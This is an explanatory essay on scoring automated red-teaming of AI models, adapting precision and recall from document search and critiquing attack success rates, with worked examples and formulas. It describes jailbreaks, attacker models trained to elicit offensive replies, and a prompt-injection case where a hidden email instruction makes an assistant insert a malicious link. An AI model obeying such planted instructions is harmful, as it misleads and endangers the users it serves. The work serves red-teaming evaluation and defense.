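# Precision and recall for automated red-teaming: can they show that generated prompts cover real attacks?

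## What automated red-teaming produces and what precision and recall measure

Automated red-teaming uses a model or program to generate inputs meant to make a target AI system misbehave. In security work, a "red team" plays the attacker against its own side. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teaming at Microsoft as emulating real-world attacks against complete systems. Automated red-teaming produces a large set of prompts, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and a record of which ones worked. Precision and recall, two scores from document search, could describe such a set. Precision is the share of generated prompts that resemble real attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that the generated prompts cover.

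### Attackers, targets and judges

The target is the model or agent under attack, together with its safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules. A prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file, that makes the model disobey its legitimate instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction. The assistant fails to separate that instruction from the text it should summarize and puts a malicious link in the summary, even though the user has done nothing unusual.

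Most automated red teams run a loop. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies or, if it is an agent, takes some action, and a judge decides whether the result counts as misbehavior. The attacker then uses the verdict to write the next prompt or, during training, to adjust its weights. The judge may be a person, a classifier, another language model or a short program that checks whether some forbidden action took place. Injections are harder to judge than jailbreaks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that an injection can aim at any behavior the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language, so no single grader fits every case.

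*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of automated red-teaming with a language model as the attacker. The attacker wrote opening questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the chatbot answered, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Working from a one-line instruction and no examples, the attacker produced half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew an offensive reply. The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward, and added a penalty to stop it from settling on a single successful question. Under the weakest penalty they tried, the trained attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Beutel and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of attackers trained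 for success, which overfit to the reward and give nearly the same attack again and again.

Current systems are much stronger. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that trained against a set of defender models while they were learning to resist it. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT‑5.6. OpenAI has also shipped a security update to the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its internal automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injection. The same prompts can therefore be used to both test and train a model, and a narrow set is harmful in either use. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added generated attacks to a defender's training. The attacks clustered on two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

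### Precision and recall in document search

Kent, Berry and colleagues (1955), in *Machine literature searching VIII*, introduced the two measures that researchers in document search still use to judge how well a search has worked. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, credits them as the first to propose such measures and gives their terms as "recall" and "relevance", which the field later renamed "precision" to avoid confusion. White (2022), in *A History of Enterprise Search 1938–2022*, gives the second term as "pertinency", but the measure is the same.

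Take an archive of 1,000 documents, 80 of them relevant to some question. A search returns 50 documents, and 40 of those are relevant. Precision is the relevant share of what came back, 40/50 = 0.8. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that came back, 40/80 = 0.5. Either number is easy to raise alone. A search that returns the whole archive has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.08, and a search that returns one safe choice has a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.01. In the notation of van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation*, where $A$ is the set of relevant documents and $B$ the set of returned ones,

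$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

The same chapter lists six quantities that Cyril Cleverdon, who led the early British tests of search systems, had named by 1966 as worth measuring. One of them, listed separately from recall, is "coverage of the collection", the extent to which the archive includes relevant matter. A search can have perfect recall even if the archive lacks most of the relevant literature.

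Security papers often use precision and recall in another sense. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, apply them to a detector that sorts jailbreaks from benign cases, where recall is the share of jailbreaks that the detector catches. These scores measure a defense and don't show whether a red team's prompts resemble anything that attackers send.

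### From documents to attacks

For red-teaming, generated prompts take the place of returned documents, and real attacks take the place of relevant ones. A precision of 0.8 would then mean that four in five generated prompts look like something a real attacker does, and a recall of 0.5 would mean that half of real attacks have a counterpart among the generated prompts. However, three features of precision and recall in document retrieval do not carry over to red-teaming.

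Precision and recall for red-teaming compare probability distributions instead of counting items in sets. An archive holds a fixed number of documents, but an attacker model can keep generating prompts for as long as someone pays for the computing. Real attacks also differ enormously in how often they occur. Thousands of people may paste the same jailbreak from a forum, while another appears once. Let P be the distribution of real attacks used as the reference, and Q the distribution of prompts that the red team generates. Precision is the share of Q that lies where real attacks lie, and recall is the share of P that lies where the red team's prompts lie. Research on document search had already partly adopted this probabilistic approach. The psychologist John Swets, whose model *Evaluation* describes, treated recall as an estimate of the probability that an item is retrieved given that it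 is relevant, and precision as an estimate of the probability that an item is relevant given that it is retrieved.

Swets still had one collection, though, in which each document was either relevant or not and either returned or not. P and Q yield two separate samples of text that may have no sentences in common. In document search, 40 correct results are 40 different relevant documents, so 40 is the numerator of both precision and recall. With attacks, the numerators can differ. For example, 40 of 50 generated prompts may all resemble the same 4 of the 80 real attacks on file. Precision is still 0.8, but recall, if each real attack counts equally, is 4/80, or 0.05. An attacker like the one that Perez and colleagues trained could have high precision and very low recall.

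The second break is that "resemble" needs a definition. A matcher, which may be a rule, a person or a model, has to decide whether a generated prompt is the same kind of attack as a real one. This is separate from the judge, which assesses what the target did. Recall is not useful if the matcher is too strict or too loose. For almost any red team, it will be close to zero if the matcher requires identical wording, and 1 if the matcher accepts any two prompts that both try to get a model to misbehave. Relevance in document search was also a human judgment, and a difficult one. Saracevic recounts that the first search test on record, in the early 1950s, collapsed because two competing groups could not agree on which documents were relevant.

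Finally, nobody has the full collection of real attacks. People testing search systems could read all 1,000 documents in a small archive, although in a large one they too had to estimate how many relevant documents they had never seen. A company's logs, by contrast, contain only the attacks sent to that company, and only the ones someone noticed are labeled. No log contains future attacks. Cleverdon's separate item matters here because a red team could have high recall against a reference that leaves out most of what attackers do.

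Researchers often use paid testers as a stand-in for real attackers, and even that comparison can show that P and Q differ noticeably. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with questions written by paid human adversaries. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the questions from the trained attackers and 2.3% of those from the untrained one. They concluded that manual and automatic red-teaming find different failures and should complement each other.

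### Attack success rate is a third quantity

Red-teaming studies usually report attack success rate (ASR) rather than precision or recall. ASR is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the target misbehaves. Damianakis and Psounis observe that it measures how often a target breaks but not in how many different ways.

Suppose two red teams each attack the same 100 scenarios and each succeed in 60. One uses a single trick every time, while the other spreads its successes evenly over eight techniques. Suppose also that real attacks on this target fall into ten equally common kinds, and that every prompt from either team belongs to one of them. Both teams have an ASR of 60% and a precision of 1, but the first has a recall of 0.1 and the second a recall of 0.8. If the developer then blocks the first team's trick, that team's ASR drops to zero, while the other's falls by an eighth at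 most. Damianakis and Psounis cite similar results for ASPIRE, another automated red-teaming system. A search that only refined what had already worked reached an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored reached 40.0% and found 81.

ASR can also be high when precision is low. Some attack methods use a model's gradients, the internal signals that guide training, to construct near-gibberish strings that defeat its safeguards. These methods can be powerful, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that hand-written jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than such strings do. A red team that relied on these strings might break a target constantly with prompts that few real attackers would send. ASR also depends on the target model. Once P is fixed, a fixed set of prompts has the same precision and recall whichever model it is used against, but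 its ASR may be 60% against one model and zero against another.

Papers also calculate ASR in different ways. Srivastava and colleagues divide the number of jailbroken responses by the number of inputs sent. Damianakis and Psounis instead calculate the share of scenarios with at least one success in the first *k* attempts. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on each scenario and succeeds once on each, its ASR is 1% by the first method and 100% by the second when *k* is 100. OpenAI's account of GPT‑Red includes both kinds of figure. GPT‑Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT‑5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, but OpenAI's chart of robustness across successive models averages over all attempts.

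Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out when two attack success rates (ASRs) can support a conclusion about which system is safer or which attack is better. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack goal, drawn from a stated distribution, succeeds under stated conditions and by a stated criterion. A comparison is sound if the two probabilities are worth comparing and the reported rates measure them well, conditions they call conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

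Published comparisons fail on both counts. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a rival, but they scored their method on the best of 392 responses to each prompt and the rival on a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$, so a large gap would be likely even between equally good methods. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using highly random sampling, and reached an ASR of 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in a study by Chu and colleagues scored 0.88 on the same model, with a somewhat different judge.

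Errors by the judge do their own damage. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, then the expected ASR is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. For this to happen, the judge must catch 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly count 16% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The same arithmetic would apply to a matcher that is stricter with one red team's style of prompt than with another's.

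Better measurement of this kind makes an ASR more trustworthy, but the ASR still doesn't measure recall. The distribution of goals in their framework describes what attackers want from the target, and a red team could achieve every goal with the same trick. A model tested on Q will later face P. The central question is whether precision and recall can show how much of P the test covered when they are computed from a finite set of generated prompts and an incomplete record of real attacks.

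## How document search estimated recall without reading every document

Researchers can check a search's precision by reading the documents it returned. Recall also depends on the relevant documents the search missed, which are unknown at the start. The first researchers to measure recall found them by reading the whole archive. As archives grew, researchers instead read the documents that a group of different searches had found, or sampled the documents that a search had not returned.

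### Judging every document

The best-known exhaustive test is Cleverdon's second collection, built at Cranfield in England in the early 1960s. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes how he built it. Cleverdon took about 200 recent research papers and asked each paper's author to write a question summarizing the problem it addressed, and to rate how relevant each cited work was to that question. Students then checked all 1,400 documents against all 221 questions, more than 309,000 pairings, and the authors judged any new documents the students thought might be relevant. The recall of any search on the collection could then be calculated by counting how many of the documents judged relevant it had found.

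Cleverdon's earlier collection was much larger, with 18,000 papers and 1,200 questions, but it avoided the problem of unknown relevant documents. He designed each question to retrieve one particular paper, and a search succeeded if it returned that paper. Tests that hide some known attacks from a red team use a similar method. The method takes little work, but it only measures whether a search finds the items that the testers already had in mind.

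Judging every document kept test collections small. By the mid-1970s, commercial systems routinely searched hundreds of thousands of documents, while researchers' collections were orders of magnitude smaller. Sanderson attributes much of the gap to researchers' insistence on knowing how many documents were relevant to each query.

### Pooling

In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a compromise they called pooling. For each topic, the results of several independent searches would go into a pool, and people would judge only the documents in it. In the standard form of the method, any document outside the pool goes unread and counts as irrelevant.

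The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992, made pooling the normal method. Each year its organizers sent a document collection and 50 topics to research groups, which ran their own systems and returned ranked lists of documents. The organizers merged the top 100 documents from each list into a pool, and an assessor read them all. Sanderson gives an average of 1,464 documents per topic, or about 73,000 judgments a year, which would take one person about 75 working days at two judgments a minute. At the same speed, judging all 528,155 documents in one of TREC's news collections for 50 topics would have taken about 27,500 working days.

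Pools miss relevant documents. Donna Harman, who led TREC, had assessors look at the documents ranked 101 to 200 and found 11% more relevant documents in a sample from the second year's collection and 21% more in the third year's. In *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) extrapolated that going down to rank 500 would have at least doubled the number of relevant documents found. He concluded that TREC's recall figures were too high but its comparisons between systems appeared to be reliable.

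Zobel supported the comparisons with a test that imitates a system arriving after the pool has closed. For each system, he removed the relevant documents that only that system had contributed, then scored it again. If the score hardly changes, the pool is fair to systems that arrive later. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, report that the average change was 2.2% for TREC's third collection and 0.5% for its fifth. Replacing one assessor with another can change scores by as much.

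Buckley and colleagues also found a system that failed this test badly. In 2005, 50 ranked lists went into the pool for a collection of about a million news stories. One list came from a system that built its queries from 250 terms common in documents already judged relevant in an older collection, without relying on the words in the topic's title. Of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool, about 405 were relevant documents that no other list had contributed. Without those 405, its score for ranking relevant documents highly would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266, a drop of nearly a quarter. The system's score was only slightly above the median.

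The pool had become too small for the collection. Search systems ranked documents containing the title words near the top of their lists. The new collection had about twice as many documents as the older one, so more of them contained those words, but the assessors had time to read only the top 55 from each list. Documents with title words filled the pool and crowded out relevant documents that used other words.

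Zobel's test can miss this bias when all the contributors share it. TREC's 2005 collection of 25 million web pages seemed acceptable, with an average change of 3.9%. But most of the systems had searched for title words, and a title word appeared, on average, in about nine out of ten of the documents judged relevant. Removing one system's contribution made little difference because the other systems missed the same kinds of documents. Buckley and colleagues considered the collection fine for comparing systems that emphasize title words but expected it to be unfair to others. Soboroff (2007) used a shallow pool to guide a random sample of further documents from a collection of this kind, and the systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool.

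### Blair and Maron's lawyers

Pooling is mainly a way to compare systems. Blair and Maron wanted to know how much a search had missed in absolute terms. Their 1985 paper, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied STAIRS, IBM's full-text search program, as a company used it to defend itself in a large lawsuit. The archive held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages.

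The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals turned these into queries and sent back the documents they found, which the lawyers graded as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyers could ask for as many revisions as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied with it, meaning they believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

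Blair and Maron calculated precision and recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

To get the second figure, the researchers had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. Sampling the whole archive was impractical because relevant documents were so rare. As Blair explains in *STAIRS Redux* (1996), most requests had only 100 to 200 of them, at most half a percent of the archive. The researchers drew a random sample from the whole archive as a control, and it contained no missed relevant documents.

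Instead, the researchers sampled places where missed documents were likely to be. Suppose a query had asked for documents containing all four terms A, B, C and D. The researchers could look at documents containing A, B and C but not D, those containing A, B and D but not C, and so on, down to documents with only one of the four. This gives $2^4 - 2 = 14$ sets, which don't overlap with one another or the original results. The researchers also widened the sets by adding synonyms. They took random samples from the sets and gave them to the lawyers, who didn't know the samples weren't ordinary search results.

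Suppose the original search returned $r$ relevant documents. If set $j$ contains $N_j$ documents, and the lawyers find $k_j$ relevant ones in a sample of $n_j$, then the estimate is

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{r}{r + \sum_j N_j k_j / n_j}.$$

Sampling error aside, this recall estimate is a maximum, because the denominator leaves out relevant documents outside all of the sets. Blair and Maron wrote that they might have found less than half of the relevant documents the searches missed.

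The searches failed mostly because people described the same things in different words. One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" along with several names. People who were critical of what had happened called it an accident, but those involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

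The evidence that the lawyers were overconfident is much stronger than the evidence for why. They may have mistaken high precision for high recall, since about four in five of the documents they saw were useful. Blair and Maron checked this by looking at the requests where the lawyers were satisfied with the first set of results. Precision on these requests was 85.4%, compared with 79% overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

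Salton (1986) made the most prominent objection in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*. He argued that 20% recall with around 75% precision is typical of narrow searches and is even a good result. He cited an evaluation of Medlars, a medical search service with 700,000 manually indexed documents, in which narrow searches had 19% recall and 80% precision. Broad searches had 89% recall and 20% precision, and they returned only 500 to 600 documents, which a determined user could read. Salton added that Blair and Maron had not compared STAIRS with a manually indexed system or a large archive with a small one. These are good reasons not to blame full-text search for the low recall, but they don't show that the 20% estimate is wrong or explain why the lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents.

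Critics also suggested that the language of litigation files is unusually varied. Blair replies that a later study by Daniel Dabney found similarly poor results in case law, where the wording should be more predictable. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, write that nobody had contradicted the original result in 35 years. However, the TREC experiments on legal search that they cite gave less uniform results, with average recall for keyword searches of 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. They also cite an experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

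### Elusion tests

Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Lawyers now often use a simpler check called an elusion test. After deciding which documents to hand over to the other side, they draw a random sample from the discarded documents, or "null set", and count how many in the sample are relevant. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant. The law firm Sidley, summarizing a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, says the null set contains both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers read and rejected.

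Suppose a legal team hands over 1,500 relevant documents and discards 100,000. It reads 1,000 of the discarded documents and finds that 5 are relevant, an elusion rate of 0.5%. The discarded pile therefore contains an estimated 500 relevant documents, and estimated recall is 1,500/(1,500 + 500) = 0.75. If the team had handed over only 100 relevant documents, the same elusion rate would mean a recall of 100/600, or about 0.17. A low elusion rate alone is therefore not evidence of high recall.

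The estimate is also imprecise when relevant documents are rare. In the fan dispute, a sample of 2,397 documents from the null set of 590,706 included two relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. This suggests that the company had missed about 490 relevant documents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,780. If the company had handed over 5,000 relevant documents, its recall could be from 0.74 to 0.99.

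EDRM's guide for legal teams, *Application of Sampling to E-Discovery Search Result Evaluation*, calculates one of these intervals incorrectly. In its example, 70 documents in a random sample of 2,500 are relevant, and the guide gives a 95% confidence interval of 26,600 to 29,400 relevant documents in the full collection. These figures imply a collection of a million documents and an estimate of 28,000 relevant ones, plus or minus 5% of that estimate. The correct interval is about 22,000 to 35,000. Webber found in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) that even the standard normal approximation is a poor guide to the uncertainty of recall in many circumstances.

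Reviewers can also accept documents that aren't relevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall and recommends sampling the accepted documents as well. In the example above, if a second reading showed that 300 of the 1,500 accepted documents were not relevant, recall would fall from 0.75 to 1,200/1,700, or about 0.71.

### Applying these methods to attacks

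Exhaustive judging could work for a small, closed log of attacks, but not for everything attackers do. Pooling is easier to apply to red-teaming. Evaluators can collect attacks on the same target from several red teams, human testers and logs, and use a matcher to group attacks of the same kind. They can then score each red team by the share of these kinds it found.

The result is recall relative to the pool. Suppose the pool contains 40 kinds of attack and a red team found 30 of them, for a score of 0.75. If real attackers use those 40 kinds and 60 others that no contributor found, the team's recall is 0.30, counting each kind equally. Blair similarly criticized a study by Carol Tenopir for not looking for relevant documents that all the searches had missed. Full-text searches in that study found an average of 3.5 relevant documents, compared with 1.2 for searches using a fixed vocabulary.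 Blair argued that if there were really 50 or 60 relevant documents per search, the difference would not be statistically significant.

A pool of attacks will be biased toward what its contributors tend to find. If all the red teams use attacker models trained on the same published jailbreaks, they will probably miss many of the same attacks, and Zobel's test may not reveal the problem. TREC's organizers encouraged groups to submit lists made with human help because those lists were rich in relevant documents. Human testers could similarly improve a pool of attacks, because Perez and colleagues found that manual and automated red-teaming turn up different failures.

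Pooling is also weaker evidence for attacks than for documents. The systems at TREC could only return documents already in the archive, whereas red teams write their own prompts. A pool made entirely by red teams samples only what red teams write, and a high score against it may be weak evidence about P, so at least some of the pool has to come from real attackers.

Elusion sampling can be used for attacks only where someone logs the traffic, because there must be records to sample. A company with a chatbot could have people read a random sample of the conversations that its attack detector did not flag. This would estimate the detector's recall, not the red team's. To learn about the red team, the company would then have to compare the attacks found in the sample with the red team's prompts.

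In legal review, Grossman and Cormack multiply the recall of the search by the recall of the reviewers. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents and the reviewers recognize 70% of those, overall recall is 49%, because reviewers never see the documents that the search missed. A red team's prompts, however, may resemble attacks that the detector missed. If the detector catches 70% of the attacks in the log and the prompts match 70% of those caught, the red team's recall on all the logged attacks could be anywhere from 49%, if the prompts match none of the missed attacks, to 79%, if they match them all. Sampling the unflagged conversations would narrow this range.

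The sample may need to be very large, because attacks can be rare in ordinary traffic. If the company reads 2,400 unflagged conversations and finds no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate is about 3/2,400, or 0.125%. A log of ten million unflagged conversations could therefore still contain 12,500 attacks. Like Blair and Maron, the company could sample conversations that have some but not all of the features of known attacks. This would find more attacks for the same effort, but it would miss any that looked completely unfamiliar, so it would only give a maximum for the detector's recall. Blair also warns that a careless search for missed items makes recall look higher, so anyone reporting such a figure should describe how thoroughly the evaluators searched.

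Developers have no such log for models that people download and run on their own computers. Evaluators then have to use the attacks they already have to estimate what is missing, for example by measuring how much two independent collections overlap.

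## Splitting the gap between two distributions into precision and recall

Scoring a red team by the share of attack kinds it found gives every kind the same weight, although attackers use some kinds far more often than others. To account for frequency, evaluators can compare P, the distribution of real attacks, with Q, the distribution of generated prompts. Several methods do this, and they can give different rankings of the same two red teams. Researchers developed most of these methods for models that generate images or ordinary text, but the mathematics also works for attacks once a matcher has sorted them into kinds.

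Suppose a matcher sorts attacks into five families, and that P and the Q of red team A are as follows.

| Family | P | Q | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| False claims of authority | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoded requests | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Gibberish strings | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Red team A has no prompts from two families that make up 20% of real attacks. 10% of its prompts are gibberish strings, which no real attacker in the reference uses. It also uses role-play too often.

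### Kullback–Leibler divergence

A standard measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of real attacks, P, and the distribution of generated prompts, Q, is zero only when the two are identical, and its value depends on which comes first. The forward divergence, KL(P‖Q), averages over real attacks, so it is large when real attackers often do something the red team rarely does. The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), averages over generated prompts, so it is large when the red team often writes something real attackers rarely write. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023), a study of methods for sampling text from language models, therefore uses the forward divergence to emphasize recall and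 the reverse divergence to emphasize precision.

For red team A, both divergences are infinite. Hidden instructions have a probability of 0.15 under P and 0 under Q, so the forward sum includes the logarithm of 0.15/0. Gibberish strings likewise make the reverse sum infinite. A red team that missed only one real attack in a million would also have an infinite forward divergence, so KL can't distinguish a tiny gap from a huge one.

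The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives every outcome at least a little probability. If the evaluator mixes Q with 1% of a uniform distribution, each missed family has a probability of 0.002, and KL(P‖Q) is about 0.77 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With 0.1%, it is about 1.22 nats. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.46 nats, which is the missed 20% of P multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. The score therefore depends heavily on how much smoothing the evaluator chooses, which is unrelated to the red team.

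The amount of smoothing can change which red team looks better. Suppose 10% of red team B's prompts fall in each of the four real families and the other 60% are gibberish. With 1% smoothing, B's forward divergence is 1.15 nats, worse than A's 0.77. With 0.1% smoothing, B's is 1.16 nats, better than A's 1.22.

An automatic smoothing rule doesn't solve the problem. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, for example, adds half a prompt to the count for every family. If A wrote 1,000 prompts in the proportions above, its forward divergence would be 1.04 nats. If it wrote 100,000 in the same proportions, the divergence would rise to 1.96, because half a prompt is a smaller share of the larger total. Red team A would appear to get worse only because it wrote more prompts. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021), in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, recommend smoothed estimators for a different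 measure, one that can't exceed 1. For KL, they cite a proof that the worst-case expected squared error is infinite for any fixed number of categories.

Evaluators who can read an attacker model's probabilities can also average the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each attack in a set of real ones. This average equals KL(P‖Q) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model, so evaluators can use it to rank several attacker models without a list of families. However, it depends on the exact wording of the attacks, so a model that used every technique but phrased its prompts differently from forum users would score badly.

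### The precision-recall curve

A more direct definition of precision and recall uses the support of each distribution, the set of outcomes with positive probability. Support precision, Q(supp P), is the share of generated prompts that belong to families real attackers use at all. For A, it is 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90. Support recall, P(supp Q), is the share of real attacks that belong to families the red team uses at all. For A, it is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. Both scores are finite and easy to interpret, but neither reflects A's overuse of role-play.

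It isn't obvious whether that overuse should count against precision or recall. Red team A writes more role-play than real attackers do, which suggests low precision, and fewer false claims of authority, which suggests low recall. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, dealt with this ambiguity by replacing the two scores with a curve. In their definition, Q has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ if P and Q share a component $\mu$ such that

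$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q.$$

Here $\nu_P$ is the part of P that the red team misses, and $\nu_Q$ is the part of Q that doesn't correspond to real attacks. Different choices of $\mu$ give different pairs of scores. A recall of 0.80 requires $\mu$ to contain role-play and false claims of authority in P's ratio of 5 to 3. Red team A writes so few false claims of authority that only 53% of Q can fit that ratio, so precision is 0.53. A precision of 0.90 instead requires A's ratio of 7 to 2. P has only enough role-play for 64% of it to fit that ratio, so recall is 0.64.

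Sajjadi and colleagues proved that the best available pairs are

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_x \min\big(\lambda P(x),\, Q(x)\big), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ can be any positive number and equals the ratio of precision to recall at that point. For red team A,

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 0.8\lambda & \lambda \le 2/3 \\ 0.5\lambda + 0.2 & 2/3 \le \lambda \le 1.4 \\ 0.9 & \lambda \ge 1.4. \end{cases}$$

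Recall stays at 0.80 until precision reaches 0.53, then falls to 0.64 as precision rises to its maximum of 0.90. The maximum recall and maximum precision, at the two ends of the curve, are the support scores. At $\lambda = 1$, precision and recall are both 0.70, the total of the last column in the table. This total is the overlap between P and Q, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q).

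The whole curve describes one fixed Q, so red team A can't move to a different point on it by changing a setting. A search engine's precision-recall curve looks similar, but the engine moves along it by returning more or fewer documents.

Sajjadi and colleagues tested the method on sets of images with known gaps. The reference set contained five classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. They compared it with one set that lacked one of the five classes and another that included a sixth. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a widely used single score, was similar for both sets, but the curves clearly differed, with lower recall for the set that lacked a class and lower precision for the set with an extra one. In a similar test with sentences on five topics, recall rose as they added topics to the comparison set.

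The researchers didn't use the class labels to group the images. They turned each image into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar items lie close together, and then grouped the embeddings into 20 clusters. Broader groups can make two distributions look more alike. Suppose an evaluator merges the last three families in the example into one family called "other", with a share of 0.20 in P and 0.10 in Q. Both of A's support scores rise to 1, the overlap rises from 0.70 to 0.80, and KL(P‖Q) falls from infinity to 0.09 nats. Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019) proved in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* that grouping always biases the curve in this direction. A recall of 0.80 over five broad families is therefore weaker evidence than the same recall over fifty narrow ones.

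Very narrow groups cause the opposite error when samples are small. A family may be missing from a sample of generated prompts only because it is rare, and the red team then appears to have missed it. For a related measure, Liu and colleagues found that, with well-chosen groups, the number of groups should grow in proportion to the cube root of the sample size. An evaluator who collects eight times as many prompts should therefore use about twice as many groups.

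### Telling real attacks from generated prompts

Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, showed that the same curve describes how hard it is to tell P from Q. Suppose a classifier sees a mixture of real attacks and generated prompts and labels each one "real" or "generated". Let $e_P$ be the share of real attacks that it labels "generated", and $e_Q$ the share of generated prompts that it labels "real". Then

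$$\alpha(\lambda) = \min\,(\lambda e_P + e_Q),$$

where the minimum is over all possible classifiers.

At $\lambda = 1$, the best classifier for the example assigns each family to whichever source uses it more. It labels role-play and gibberish as generated and the other three families as real. It misclassifies the 50% of real attacks that use role-play and the 20% of generated prompts that make false claims of authority, so $\alpha(1)$ = 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. On an equal mixture of the two sources, this classifier would be right 65% of the time.

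An evaluator can use this result without a list of families by training a classifier on some of the data and measuring its errors on the rest. Simon and colleagues proved that any classifier worse than the best one gives precision and recall scores that are either correct or too high. A classifier that guesses at random has error rates that add up to 1, so it would give any red team a precision and recall of 1 at $\lambda = 1$. A high score can therefore come from a realistic red team or a poor classifier. A low score on a large enough test set is stronger evidence because the classifier must have found a real difference.

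The classifier may rely on an irrelevant difference, though. Suppose real jailbreaks contain many misspellings, while an attacker model spells everything correctly. A classifier could separate the two almost perfectly, and recall would be close to zero even if the attacker model used every known technique. Simon and colleagues describe the same problem with images. Even good generators leave small artifacts, so a perfect classifier of raw images would find no overlap. They trained their classifiers on embeddings instead, to focus on features that matter. For attacks, the embedding would partly replace the matcher, and a poor embedding could hide important differences or exaggerate trivial ones.

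The classifier method did better than clustering in several tests. In one, about 60% of the faces in the reference set and all of the faces in the comparison set were female. The correct curve has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.6 and then drops sharply. The classifier reproduced the drop, but clustering blurred it however many clusters the researchers used. In another test, each set contained 80 classes of image. Clustering put images from both sets in the same clusters and greatly overstated the overlap.

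### Rényi frontiers and MAUVE

Support scores, KL and the precision-recall curve look like separate inventions, but Djolonga and colleagues showed that they are closely related. They used the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order $a$:

$$D_a(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log\sum_x P(x)^a\, Q(x)^{1-a}.$$

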